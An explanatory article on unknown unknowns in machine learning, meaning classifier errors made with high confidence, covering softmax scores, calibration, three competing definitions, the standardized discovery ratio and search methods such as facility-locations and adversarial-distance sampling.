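# Unknown unknowns in machine learning: how high-confidence errors are defined and measured

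## Confidence scores and the errors they miss

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is a mistake that a model makes with high confidence. For example, a program that sorts photographs might label a dog as a cat and assign that label a probability of 97%. Nothing in the output distinguishes this answer from correct ones with the same score. A mistake made with low confidence is called a known unknown, because the score gives the user some warning. Researchers have studied unknown unknowns under that name since about 2011, mostly in classifiers, but they disagree about which mistakes the term covers.

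### How a confidence score comes about

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and picks one label from a fixed list. A neural network usually gets there in two steps. It computes a raw number for every label on the list, and a function called softmax then turns those numbers into probabilities. If zₖ is the raw number for label k, the probability of that label is

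pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the labels. Say the labels are cat, dog and toad, and the raw numbers for one photograph are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 23.80, and dividing by that total gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The photograph gets the label "cat", and the largest probability, 0.844, is the confidence score.

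The formula does not take into account whether the prediction is correct. Doubling the raw numbers to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.98, even though the photograph and the order of the labels stay the same. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the listed labels, so a photograph of a horse is labeled a cat, a dog or a toad, possibly with a high score. The only way to find out whether a score of 0.98 can be trusted is to compare predictions with correct answers.

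*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) includes an invented table of a model's predictions and confidence scores for nine pictures, three of which the model gets wrong. One error is a known unknown, a cat that the model labels a dog with a confidence of 0.51, with toad close behind at 0.44. Another is a dog that the model labels a toad at 0.92, the highest score in the table, so anyone who used the scores to decide which pictures to check first would have checked that one last.

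The true label is the correct answer for an input, whether or not anyone has written it down. It can differ from the recorded label, which is the answer stored in the dataset. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) warns students in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that people who label data make mistakes and that some inputs are ambiguous. Pavlovic gives the example of a small, pixelated picture on which the annotators disagree. A common fix is to record the majority vote, which leaves no trace of the disagreement in the dataset.

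### The white dog

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example that later papers retell. Suppose a model is trained on photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. The shape of the nose, the whiskers and the eyes would all help to tell the animals apart, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these photographs, so the model may use only colour. It would then classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

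Lakkaraju and colleagues then built a version with real images. They took 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, set half aside for testing, and kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half. Their search method sorted the confident "cat" predictions into groups of similar images and sampled from each. It sampled repeatedly from a group of brown dogs and from a group of white chihuahuas, which it exhausted. It sampled less often from a group of white cats, which contained few errors because the training data had included white cats. The experiment shows that a gap in the training data is enough to produce such errors, and that they occur in clusters. It doesn't measure how common they are in practice, because the researchers introduced the gap deliberately.

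A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs on which two labels tie. For a model that goes by colour alone, the boundary runs somewhere through the greys. Ordinary errors occur close to it. For example, the model might label a mid-grey dog a cat with a confidence of 0.55. The white dog is about as far from the boundary as a dog can be, on the wrong side, and the paler its coat, the higher the model's confidence. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) depict low-confidence errors along the boundary and unknown unknowns in patches deep inside the region of one class. These patches are blind spots, where the model repeatedly makes high-confidence errors on similar inputs.

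Instead of waiting for high-confidence errors to turn up, researchers can also look for them by making a small change to an input, called a perturbation, and checking whether the prediction changes. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a film review complaining that the director uses stock footage in a "haphazard" manner. A program replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless". The review was still negative, but the classifier misclassified the edited text with high confidence. This counts as an error only because the edit didn't change the true label, which is much less obvious with other edits.

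### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Pavlovic's example uses ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.7. If seven are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only four are right, it is overconfident. In a fully calibrated model, confidence matches accuracy at every level from 0 to 1.

Overconfidence is common. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) describe it as a well-known problem in modern neural networks and give the example of a weather model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on a set of days, only 70% of which turn out wet. Standard repairs adjust the scores after training so that they match the observed accuracy.

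A repair of this kind would not get rid of unknown unknowns, because calibration is a property of a group of predictions. A perfectly calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at 0.95 confidence will still get about five of them wrong, each with high confidence. In Nizri and colleagues' own rain model, the repair reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, but accuracy rose only from 79.5% to 79.7%, so the model was still wrong on about one day in five.

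A calibrated score can be useless for telling correct answers from errors. In Pavlovic's example, a model labels ten pictures "cat", each with a confidence of 0.7, and seven of them are cats. The model is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but the three errors have the same score as the seven correct answers.

### Why confident predictions go unchecked

People have limited time for checking a model's outputs, so they often use confidence scores to decide which ones to check. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) described this practice with the example of a person looking at a photo only when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat. Confidence scores still serve this purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast models for routine decisions, describes systems that pass low-confidence cases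 to a more expensive model and others that put them first in line for human review.

Using confidence scores to choose which predictions to check works as long as the scores drop when the model errs. That isn't guaranteed, although Google Research was reassured to see that confidence did correlate with performance. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, a 2026 paper on predicting "likes" from Luxembourgish user data, tested an eight-billion-parameter language model that was right only 54% of the time. Its average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, so a reviewer using those scores would have done hardly better than by picking predictions at random.

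A confident error does harm largely because of what people then fail to do. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2022) studies models that predict which students will succeed in online courses. If such a model wrongly predicts success, an instructor may not help a student who needs it. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) argues more generally that a rational user prepares least for errors in the predictions that look safest, so those errors do the most damage.

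Evidence is mixed on how much people rely on a model's confidence score. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, think it likely that decision makers use a model's uncertainty to judge how much to trust a prediction. Nizri and colleagues cite one study in which displaying confidence had minimal effect on people's trust, and another in which it helped people adjust their trust but did not by itself improve the joint decisions of person and model. In their own rain experiment, 150 people saw forecasts from five versions of a system and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Reported trust was about the same for all five, although people's decisions tracked some versions more closely than others. The idea that people miss high-confidence errors because they trust the score is therefore weakly supported. But people can miss these errors even if they don't trust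 the score, because when software sends only low-confidence cases to a reviewer, the reviewer never sees a high-confidence error such as the white dog.

These errors also don't always come to light on their own. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost note that a bank that misses a fraudulent card payment will eventually hear from the customer. But a firm that screens web pages for hate speech, so that advertisers can avoid them, usually never learns that it let a page through.

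Someone therefore has to search for these errors, and needs true labels to recognize them. The literature uses the term "oracle" for a person or procedure that supplies true labels on request, usually at a cost. In the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the cost of labeling a text grows with its length, and the search must stop after a fixed number of requests.

Checking the cases where the model is least certain is a poor way to spend such a budget, because unknown unknowns are errors made with high confidence. Much of active learning, the field that studies which examples are most worth labelling, does prioritise uncertain cases, but it aims to improve a model during training, and near misses are useful for that. For finding unknown unknowns, Attenberg and colleagues write, these strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". If the queue starts with the lowest confidence,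 the white dog comes at the very end, long after the budget has run out.

Attenberg and colleagues accept that someone who labelled only low-confidence cases would find the most errors, but they object that these would all be known unknowns.

Random checking avoids this bias but can be impractically slow. Attenberg and colleagues assume that 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and imagine a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the pages in each class. A random sample of 20,000 pages would then include about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier would miss about one of them. To find that page, reviewers would have to read all 20,000, and they would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had flagged.

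### The name and its three definitions

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002. When a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, he distinguished known knowns from known unknowns and added that "there're also unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know" (CNN transcript, 2002). American defence contractors and officers had used the expression since the 1960s.

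Attenberg and colleagues open their 2011 workshop paper with Rumsfeld's words and describe a game that pays people to find a classifier's confident mistakes. They published a longer journal version in 2015. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite that version for the term "unknown unknowns", as do Bansal and Weld.

Rumsfeld's term fits classifier errors a little loosely. He was talking about questions that nobody has thought to ask, whereas a classifier's error is a prediction on a known question, with no sign that the prediction is wrong. Attenberg and colleagues stay closer to Rumsfeld when they write that an unknown unknown becomes a known unknown once somebody has found it. Most later papers define the term by the confidence score alone, so a white dog labelled "cat" at 0.97 remains an unknown unknown even after the error has been found.

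There are now three competing definitions. Lippmann and colleagues count every wrong prediction at or above a chosen confidence threshold, provided any perturbation left the true label unchanged. Maurer and Bennette look for errors that occur more often than the confidence scores predict, since even a well-calibrated score of 0.95 implies some errors. The third, which draws on Bansal and Weld's work on blind spots, treats an unknown unknown as evidence of a gap in what the model has learned.

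In the earlier example of 100 predictions at 0.95, five were wrong. Under the threshold definition, all five are unknown unknowns. By Maurer and Bennette's standard, the hundred predictions contain no excess errors, because five is the number expected from the scores. If all five errors are white dogs, the model has a blind spot, even though it is perfectly calibrated at 0.95.

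## Counting every wrong prediction above a confidence threshold

The most widely used of the three definitions is the one based on a confidence threshold, written τ (the Greek letter tau). Lippmann and colleagues give the fullest version. Suppose a text has the true label y, and a model predicts the label y′ with confidence c. The prediction is an unknown unknown if it meets three conditions:

1. The predicted label differs from the true label (y′ ≠ y).
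2. The confidence is at or above the threshold (c ≥ τ).
3. If someone altered the text, the altered text has the same true label as the original.

Their example is a message whose writer is "honestly so sad". After a program replaced "sad" with "dejected", the classifier labelled the message positive with a confidence of 0.94. The message is still negative and 0.94 is above their threshold of 0.65, so the error is an unknown unknown. For unaltered text, only the first two conditions matter.

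An altered text keeps the original text's label, y, and the prediction is compared with that label. The table below covers all eight combinations, using a threshold of 0.65 and invented edits of one negative review, "The plot is dull". "The plot is tedious" is still negative, but "The plot is never dull" is positive.

| Edited review | Prediction | Differs from the original's label? | Confidence ≥ τ? | True label preserved? | Name |
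|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is tedious | positive, 0.94 | yes | yes | yes | unknown unknown |
| The plot is tedious | positive, 0.55 | yes | no | yes | known unknown |
| The plot is tedious | negative, 0.94 | no | yes | yes | correct prediction |
| The plot is tedious | negative, 0.55 | no | no | yes | correct prediction (low confidence) |
| The plot is never dull | positive, 0.94 | yes | yes | no | invalid altered example (the model is right) |
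| The plot is never dull | positive, 0.55 | yes | no | no | invalid altered example (the model is right) |
| The plot is never dull | negative, 0.94 | no | yes | no | invalid altered example (the model is confidently wrong) |
| The plot is never dull | negative, 0.55 | no | no | no | invalid altered example (the model is wrong, with low confidence) |

Without the condition on altered texts, a model that correctly called "The plot is never dull" positive with 0.94 confidence would be counted as making a confident error. But the condition also excludes a real error if a model calls the same sentence negative with 0.94 confidence. That error would count if the sentence were a separate example with its own label.

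Vandenhof and Law deliberately look for such errors. They show a crowd worker a positive review that the model has classified correctly, together with a rule that approximates the model's behaviour, such as "contains 'best' and does not contain 'bad'". The worker rewrites the review to make it negative while still fitting the rule. If the model still confidently predicts "positive", they count the error as an unknown unknown. This doesn't really conflict with Lippmann and colleagues, because the third condition is needed only when researchers reuse the old label, and here the worker supplies a new true label.

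### From a sliding reward to a fixed threshold

The first work on unknown unknowns used no confidence threshold. In 2011, Attenberg and colleagues ran a game in which players submitted web pages they expected a classifier to get wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the maximum of 50 cents, and one at 75% earned proportionally less.

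Lakkaraju and colleagues replaced the sliding scale with a cut-off and turned the hunt into an optimization problem. The designer of the system first picks a critical class, meaning a predicted class in which false positives are costly. In their experiment with cats and dogs, the critical class is "cat", so the errors they want are dogs that the model calls cats. The search covers only inputs that the model has assigned to the critical class with confidence above the threshold. An oracle supplies true labels one at a time, up to a budget of B requests, which they set at 20% of the inputs in the search. Each request has a utility of

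u(x) = 1[true label of x ≠ critical class] − γ · cost(x),

where the first term is 1 if the input turns out to be an error and 0 otherwise. The cost of labelling lies between 0 and 1, and γ, which they set at 0.2, controls how much it matters. Every photograph costs 1 to label, so finding an error earns 0.8 and checking a correct prediction loses 0.2. A search that finds 15 errors in 50 requests therefore scores 15 − 10 = 5. For texts, the shortest costs 0 and the longest costs 1.

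The aim is to choose the sequence of requests with the highest total utility. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method first draws one input from each group of similar inputs, then picks the group with the best combination of average utility so far and uncertainty about that average. On the photographs, it lost less utility relative to an ideal strategy than random selection or checking the least confident predictions in the search first. It also did better than two methods that chose the images least similar to the training data, although Lakkaraju and colleagues' method had no access to that data.

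Confidence determines which inputs enter the search but doesn't affect the reward. An error at 0.66 confidence earns the same reward as one at 0.99, whereas Attenberg and colleagues would have paid more for the error at 0.99.

Bansal and Weld kept the critical class and the budget but dropped the labelling cost from the formula. If Q is the set of inputs sent to the oracle and M(q) is the model's prediction for input q, they write the discovered unknown unknowns as

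S = {q ∈ Q : y_q ≠ M(q) and c_q > τ}.

The utility of a search is then the number of inputs in S, though Bansal and Weld go on to reject this count in favour of a measure that rewards variety. Bansal and Weld's formula requires confidence strictly above τ, while Lippmann and colleagues also accept a score equal to τ. S contains only the errors that someone has found, so it may be small just because the search had a small budget.

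### Why researchers use this definition

The definition works on a black box, a model whose inner workings and training data are hidden from the user, because it requires only the predicted label, a confidence score and the true label. Lakkaraju and colleagues had in mind courts and hospitals, where people use models they cannot inspect. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives a similar example of a physician who should test a diagnostic tool before relying on it.

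The same kind of count works for chatbots. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer chatbots 60 cases, mostly on Indian contract law, and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They counted wrong verdicts with a score of 9 or 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT, which corresponds to 19, 9 and 4 of the 60 cases. They reached Meta AI through WhatsApp and did not know which model was answering. They also told the chatbots to rule like a Supreme Court judge, and they concede that this may have raised the confidence scores.

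A second advantage is that one true label settles a case. *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) shows a photograph of an airplane that a model labelled "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. The model had been trained only on zebras, birds and trains. Anyone who looks at the photograph can confirm the error without knowing how the model does on other images. It takes more than one error to show that a model errs more often than its confidence scores imply, or that it has a blind spot.

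The best argument for the definition is that it fits the practice of checking only low-confidence predictions. According to *The Science of Rejection* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2021), almost every deployed system has a threshold above which it simply applies the prediction. If τ is set to that threshold, the unknown unknowns are exactly the errors that the system acts on without review.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied JEV, a cheap model that judges which of two AI-written responses is better. If JEV's confidence is high enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise, the case goes to a slower and more expensive model. JEV made between 12% and 21% of its errors on these comparisons with a confidence of 0.9 or more. With a cut-off of 0.9, those errors would stand and the rest would go to the second model. For GPT-6, which was more accurate overall, the share was 25%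 to 41%, so its errors would be harder to catch this way.

Han and colleagues show why it can make sense to stop counting an error when its confidence falls below the threshold, even though the prediction is still wrong. They trained a model on three kinds of object and tested it on six. In the first round, it got all 529 images of the kinds missing from its training data wrong, with an average confidence of 0.785. They then added images of those kinds and retrained the model. It still made mistakes on them, but its confidence in those mistakes dropped significantly within two or three rounds. Software can discard predictions below the threshold or send them to a person.

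All this holds only if τ is also the threshold above which the system accepts predictions without review. If τ is 0.65, an error made with confidence 0.7 is an unknown unknown, but a system that accepts only predictions at 0.9 or above would have sent it for review.

### What a critical class leaves out

Searching a single critical class requires fewer labels, but it finds only inputs wrongly assigned to that class. If the critical class is "cat", the search can find a white dog classified as a cat but not a black cat classified as a dog, however confident the model is. Lakkaraju and colleagues use "positive" as the critical class in their movie-review experiments, so they look for negative reviews classified as positive and ignore the reverse.

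The critical class is easy to get wrong. For the firm that screens web pages for advertisers, the severe error is hate speech that the classifier labels harmless, so the critical class has to be "harmless". If it were "hate speech", the search would cover only pages that the classifier had already flagged, and every error it found would be a harmless page. Attenberg and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. They solved it by splitting the game into two tasks, one for each type of error.

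Maurer and Bennette use "critical class" for the true class that the model fails to predict, while Lakkaraju and colleagues use it for the class that the model wrongly predicts. In the movie-review data, both look for negative reviews that the model labels positive, but the critical class is "negative" for Maurer and Bennette and "positive" for Lakkaraju and colleagues.

The definition itself doesn't limit the search to one critical class. Lakkaraju and colleagues say their method would work for any class, and Vandenhof and Law restrict themselves to one "for simplicity". With two classes, a second search would cover the other class. With six, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, searching one critical class leaves out confident predictions of the other five. Han and colleagues therefore argue that a search should include every high-confidence prediction. This takes a lot of human work,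 since their own method compares the model's interpretation of each test image with captions from five people.

### What the user still has to decide

The definition takes the true label as given. Attenberg and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that nobody would dispute the correct answer once it was known. This is reasonable when labeling an airplane, but less so when labeling a lukewarm film review.

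The user also has to choose τ, and the right value depends on what an error costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a person should check a field that software has read from a document. Let q be the probability that the field is correct, L the loss from an error, k the cost of a review and r the probability that the field is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the field costs (1 − q)L on average and reviewing it costs k + rL, so review is cheaper if

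q < 1 − r − k/L.

Suppose a review costs $2 and leaves an error 5% of the time, and let q be the probability that a field's prediction is correct. If an error costs $100, every field with q below 0.93 should be reviewed. If an error costs $10, the threshold falls to 0.75. The same system may therefore need different thresholds for different fields, and the rule works only if the confidence score is a fair estimate of q.

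Even with a fixed threshold, the same count gives very different percentages depending on what it is divided by. If a model makes 1,000 predictions, 500 of them confident, and gets 20 of the confident ones and 80 of the others wrong, the unknown unknowns are 2% of all predictions, 4% of confident predictions and 20% of errors. John and colleagues' figures match a share of all cases, while Li and colleagues report a share of errors. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) prefers the share of confident answers that are wrong, because users can judge from it how far to trust a confident answer. At a threshold of 0.9, that share was 3.9% on a set of biology questions, 7.5% on cybersecurity questions and 38.1% on questions about scientific literature, although the last figure is based on only 21 answers.

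Finally, the definition does not separate surprising errors from those expected given the confidence scores. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) argues that methods rewarded for finding errors above a threshold "may simply be discovering errors by random chance".

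## Counting only errors beyond what the confidence predicts

A calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the predictions it makes with 0.7 confidence. If the threshold τ is 0.65, all of those errors count as unknown unknowns. Maurer and Bennette object that a search using the threshold definition may therefore only confirm that the model is as accurate as its confidence scores indicate. They care about errors beyond the number the scores predict, because a user who relies on the scores cannot plan for them.

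### How many errors to expect

Suppose a calibrated model makes n predictions at or above the threshold, with confidence scores c₁ to cₙ. Prediction i is wrong with probability 1 − cᵢ, so it adds 1 − cᵢ to the expected number of errors. Expected values add up even if the errors are related to each other, which gives

expected errors = Σᵢ (1 − cᵢ) = n × (1 − average confidence).

For example, five predictions with confidences of 0.65, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 should contain 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1 error. If 1,000 predictions are spread evenly between 0.65 and 1, their average confidence is 0.825, so a perfectly calibrated model would have about 175 unknown unknowns under the threshold definition. Raising τ to 0.9 would leave about 286 predictions and 14 expected errors.

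Computing the sum requires no true labels, so engineers also use average confidence to estimate a model's accuracy on new data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes this method, which requires adjusting overconfident scores first.

### The standardized discovery ratio

Maurer and Bennette compare the errors that a search finds with the errors that the scores predict. If Q is the set of inputs whose true labels the oracle has supplied, the standardized discovery ratio (SDR) is

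SDR = (number of errors in Q) / Σ_{q∈Q} (1 − c_q).

The SDR is adapted from the standardized mortality ratio, which divides the deaths among a group of patients by the number expected from the patients' initial risks. An SDR of 1 means the search found as many errors as the confidence scores predicted.

Say a tester queries 200 predictions with an average confidence of 0.85. The scores predict 200 × 0.15 = 30 errors. If the tester finds 45, the SDR is 45 / 30 = 1.5.

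Luck is an unlikely explanation for this excess if the 200 predictions are a random sample. If the model is calibrated and its errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of errors is at most √(200 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 5, so 45 errors is roughly three standard deviations too many. With only 20 predictions, all at 0.85, the expected number of errors is three, and a calibrated model would make five or more about one time in six, so an SDR of 1.67 (five errors) from 20 queries is weak evidence.

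### When a ratio above 1 proves overconfidence

In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sean Sisti prove that if queries are drawn independently and at random from the evaluation data and the expected SDR is above 1, then at some level of confidence the model is right less often than its scores imply.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at every confidence level c, the model is right at least a fraction c of the time. Then each query adds 1 − c to the number of errors predicted and, on average, at most 1 − c to the number found, so the expected SDR is at most 1. If the expected SDR is above 1, the model must be right less than a fraction c of the time for at least one level c.

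One step in the published proof is loose because it divides the expected number of errors by the expected sum, and the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages. The conclusion still holds because the denominator is constant once the queries' confidence scores are fixed, and the argument works for each possible set of scores.

The theorem does not cover a query set chosen by a search, as Bennette, Maurer and Sisti point out. In the earlier example, 100 predictions at 0.95 included five errors, all of them white dogs. If a search targets pale animals and finds all five errors in ten queries, the expected number of errors is 0.5 and the SDR is 10, although the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.95. Average confidence, when used to estimate accuracy, has the same limitation, because a search deliberately draws an unrepresentative sample. According to *Regime-Conditional Verification*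 (2026), the estimate is unbiased for a uniformly drawn sample, provided that the scores are calibrated on the data the sample comes from.

Errors can far exceed the number the scores predict, even in cases less striking than the white dog. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a model that gives two regions of inputs the same score of 0.7. The model is right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in the other, which averages 70%. A search that queried 100 inputs from the weaker region would find about 40 errors where the scores predict 30, for an SDR of 1.33.

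A high SDR from a search is still informative. If every input had exactly the chance of error implied by its score, nothing else about the input, such as its colour, would help to predict an error. Each query would then add as much on average to the predicted errors as to the errors found, so no search could find more errors than predicted except by luck. If a search finds more than luck can explain, the scores must be too high for the kind of input it selected, even if they are right on average.

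Statisticians have turned this kind of reasoning into formal tests. *Bet on Features* (2026) audits models that forecast quantiles by having a hypothetical sceptic bet against the forecasts, using earlier results to choose each bet. If the forecasts are calibrated, the sceptic cannot expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence of miscalibration no matter when the betting stops. The weakest requirement in this framework is calibration on average, and the strongest is calibration with respect to every listed feature of the input. A search for unknown unknowns can reveal that a model meets the first requirement but not the second.

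### A reward for improbable errors

SDR measures a finished search. To steer a search towards overconfidence, Maurer and Bennette needed a reward for each error, and they chose

r(c) = log(1/(1 − c)).

If a model is calibrated, a tester has to query about 1/(1 − c) predictions at confidence c to find an error. That is ten queries at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. The reward is the logarithm of this number. Maurer and Bennette explain in their 2018 preprint that they took the logarithm to keep the search from spending its limited budget on extremely rare errors. The table uses natural logarithms.

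| Confidence | Queries needed per error, if calibrated | Reward for an error | Average reward per query, if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

An error at 0.99 confidence scores more than four times as much as one at 0.65, but such errors are so rare in a calibrated model that searching for them yields a much lower expected score per query. Predictions at 0.95 would have to be wrong about 12% of the time, instead of the 5% their confidence implies, to match the expected score of calibrated predictions at 0.65. The logarithmic score therefore favours searching at lower confidence, and mild overconfidence near the top of the scale may go unexplored.

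*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) weights each error by 1/(1 − c), without the logarithm. Its Calibrated Size Ratio is the sum of these weights divided by the number of predictions, right or wrong. Each prediction from a calibrated model contributes 1 to the sum on average, whatever its confidence, so the ratio should be close to 1, as with SDR. Only overconfidence raises the average.

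The two ratios can differ sharply. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.99 and 100 at 0.71. The scores predict one error in the first hundred and 29 in the second. If the model makes six errors in the first hundred and 24 in the second, the total is 30, as predicted, and the SDR is 1. But the Calibrated Size Ratio is 3.4, because each error at 0.99 counts as 100 and each error at 0.71 as only about 3.4. By Martin-Maroto and colleagues' formula, this ratio is nearly five standard deviations above 1.

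This ratio, however, is extremely sensitive to errors at scores near 1. On fifteen datasets, Martin-Maroto and colleagues adjusted the confidence scores with isotonic regression, a standard method that can raise a score to exactly 1 if all similar predictions in a held-out sample were right. Their ratio was then more than three standard deviations above 1 on ten of the datasets, compared with two before the adjustment, and on several it exceeded 100,000. A handful of errors at a score of almost 1 can produce such a figure, whereas in SDR each of them counts as one error.

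### The facility-locations search

Maurer and Bennette borrowed the rest of their method from the problem of where to build warehouses. A company wants each new warehouse to be profitable, but it also wants every customer to have one nearby. In their version, the errors found so far are the warehouses and the test inputs are the customers. If S is the set of errors found, X the set of n test inputs and d the distance between two inputs, the utility of a search is

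W = Σ_{q∈S} log(1/(1 − c_q)) − (1/n) Σ_{x∈X} min_{q∈S} d(x, q).

The subtracted term is the average distance from a test input to the nearest error found, so the search scores higher when the errors it finds are spread across the test inputs. At each step, it queries the input with the highest expected gain. To estimate the chance that an input is an error, it fits a logistic regression to the labels obtained so far, using the confidence score and the input's features. Until those labels include at least one error and one correct prediction, it uses 1 − c as the estimate.

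Maurer and Bennette tested the search on four datasets, using classifiers they had trained on deliberately unrepresentative data. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 test points from each dataset and allowed 100 queries per sample. They compared the search with Lakkaraju and colleagues' search, Bansal and Weld's search, and a simple rule that queries points in order of increasing confidence, starting just above 0.65. Maurer and Bennette thought Bansal and Weld's search favoured likely errors near the threshold. Their conference poster lists the confidence ranges in which each classifier was most overconfident.

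| Dataset and task | Gap in the training data | Most overconfident range | SDR by method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang04, subjective or objective sentences | a group of mostly objective sentences | 0.65–0.80 | all four similar |
| Pang05, positive or negative sentences | a group of mostly negative sentences | 0.65–0.80 | all four similar |
| McAuley15, positive or negative Amazon reviews | electronics only, tested on books | 0.85–1.00 | facility-locations typically highest |
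| Kaggle13, cats or dogs | no black cats | 0.75–0.95 | facility-locations median 1.2 times Bansal and Weld's, 1.6 times the other two |

When the overconfidence lay just above the threshold, the simple rule did as well as any other method. The facility-locations search had an advantage only when the excess errors were at higher confidence. A tester cannot know in advance where the errors are, so there is good reason to prefer a method that works in both cases. But the search needs time to learn, and the poster describes its improvement with a larger budget as potentially "slow and inconsistent". The medians also come from a thousand runs, and a tester with one dataset gets only one, so the tester's result could differ from the median.

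### Finding errors by how easily a prediction flips

The search that Bennette, Maurer and Sisti introduced in 2020 is guided by how much an image has to change before the classifier changes its prediction, which can be calculated without labels. The calculation starts from a heavily altered version of the image, such as one full of random noise, for which the classifier already makes a different prediction. It then moves this version back towards the original in small random steps, as long as the prediction stays different. The average change per pixel in the final version measures how easily the prediction flips.

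Confident predictions usually take a larger change to the image to flip, so the researchers fit a curve of the typical change at each level of confidence. An image's adversarial distance is the change that flips its prediction minus the typical change at that confidence. For example, if two photographs are both labelled "cat" at 0.9, where the typical change is 4 units per pixel, and their predictions flip after 1 and 6 units, their distances are −3 and +2. The search sends the photograph with −3 to the oracle first.

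A classifier may sometimes rely on patterns that predict the label in its training data but mean nothing to people. Small changes to the input can destroy these patterns, so a prediction that flips unusually easily may deserve less confidence than the classifier gives it.

The oracle labels only the original image, so this count, unlike Lippmann and colleagues', does not depend on whether the alteration preserved the true label.

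They tested the search on three image collections, each with a different built-in weakness:

- The cat and dog photographs again lacked black cats in training.
- A classifier that labelled faces as male or female learned from colour photographs and faced greyscale ones in the test.
- A classifier that separated shoes from other footwear trained for 75 passes through the data when 25 would have been enough, so that it overfitted.

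Each method ran 1,000 times, with 50 queries per run, on random sets of 2,000 images that the classifier had assigned to the critical class with confidence above 0.65. The adversarial-distance search had the highest average SDR on all three collections. On the cat and dog images, its SDR was about 4 after 20 queries and still above 2 after 50. Random checking, lowest-confidence-first checking, and the searches of Lakkaraju and colleagues and of Bansal and Weld all stayed close to 1 on those images. They were also near 1 on footwear and near 2 on faces.

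The cat and dog classifier showed very little overconfidence overall, so an average over all its predictions would not have suggested a problem. The adversarial-distance search found more errors than random checking did, and the comparison is especially clear because both methods queried images with similar confidence. Most of the first few errors the search found were dogs with light fur or on a light background, much like the white dog.

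Lowest-confidence-first checking and Bansal and Weld's search would have ranked highest by number of errors alone. They found the most errors because they queried less confident predictions, where the confidence scores already predict more errors.

The result on faces is less impressive than it looks, because even random checking finds nearly twice as many errors as the confidence scores predict. The researchers had adjusted the scores with temperature scaling, a standard correction, but the adjustment did not account for greyscale images. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 98% on the validation images to 81% in the test.

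*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* extended the method to numerical data in 2021 and tested it with 100 runs of 50 queries on each of three datasets. On recordings of nasal and oral speech sounds, the adversarial-distance search quickly reached an SDR of about 2. The facility-locations search reached the same level, but only after it had found a first error to learn from. On the Pang04 sentences, a different classifier showed little or no overconfidence. The adversarial-distance search scored about 1 there and the others scored less, though all of them would have made discoveries under a simple count of errors above a confidence threshold.

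### Expected errors still do harm

An error that the confidence scores predict can do as much damage as an unexpected one. Suppose one model makes 1,000 predictions with 0.70 confidence and gets 300 wrong, while another makes 1,000 with 0.99 confidence and gets 20 wrong. The first has an SDR of 1 and the second an SDR of 2, but the first makes fifteen times as many errors. A developer could also bring a high SDR down to 1 by lowering the confidence scores, without correcting any predictions.

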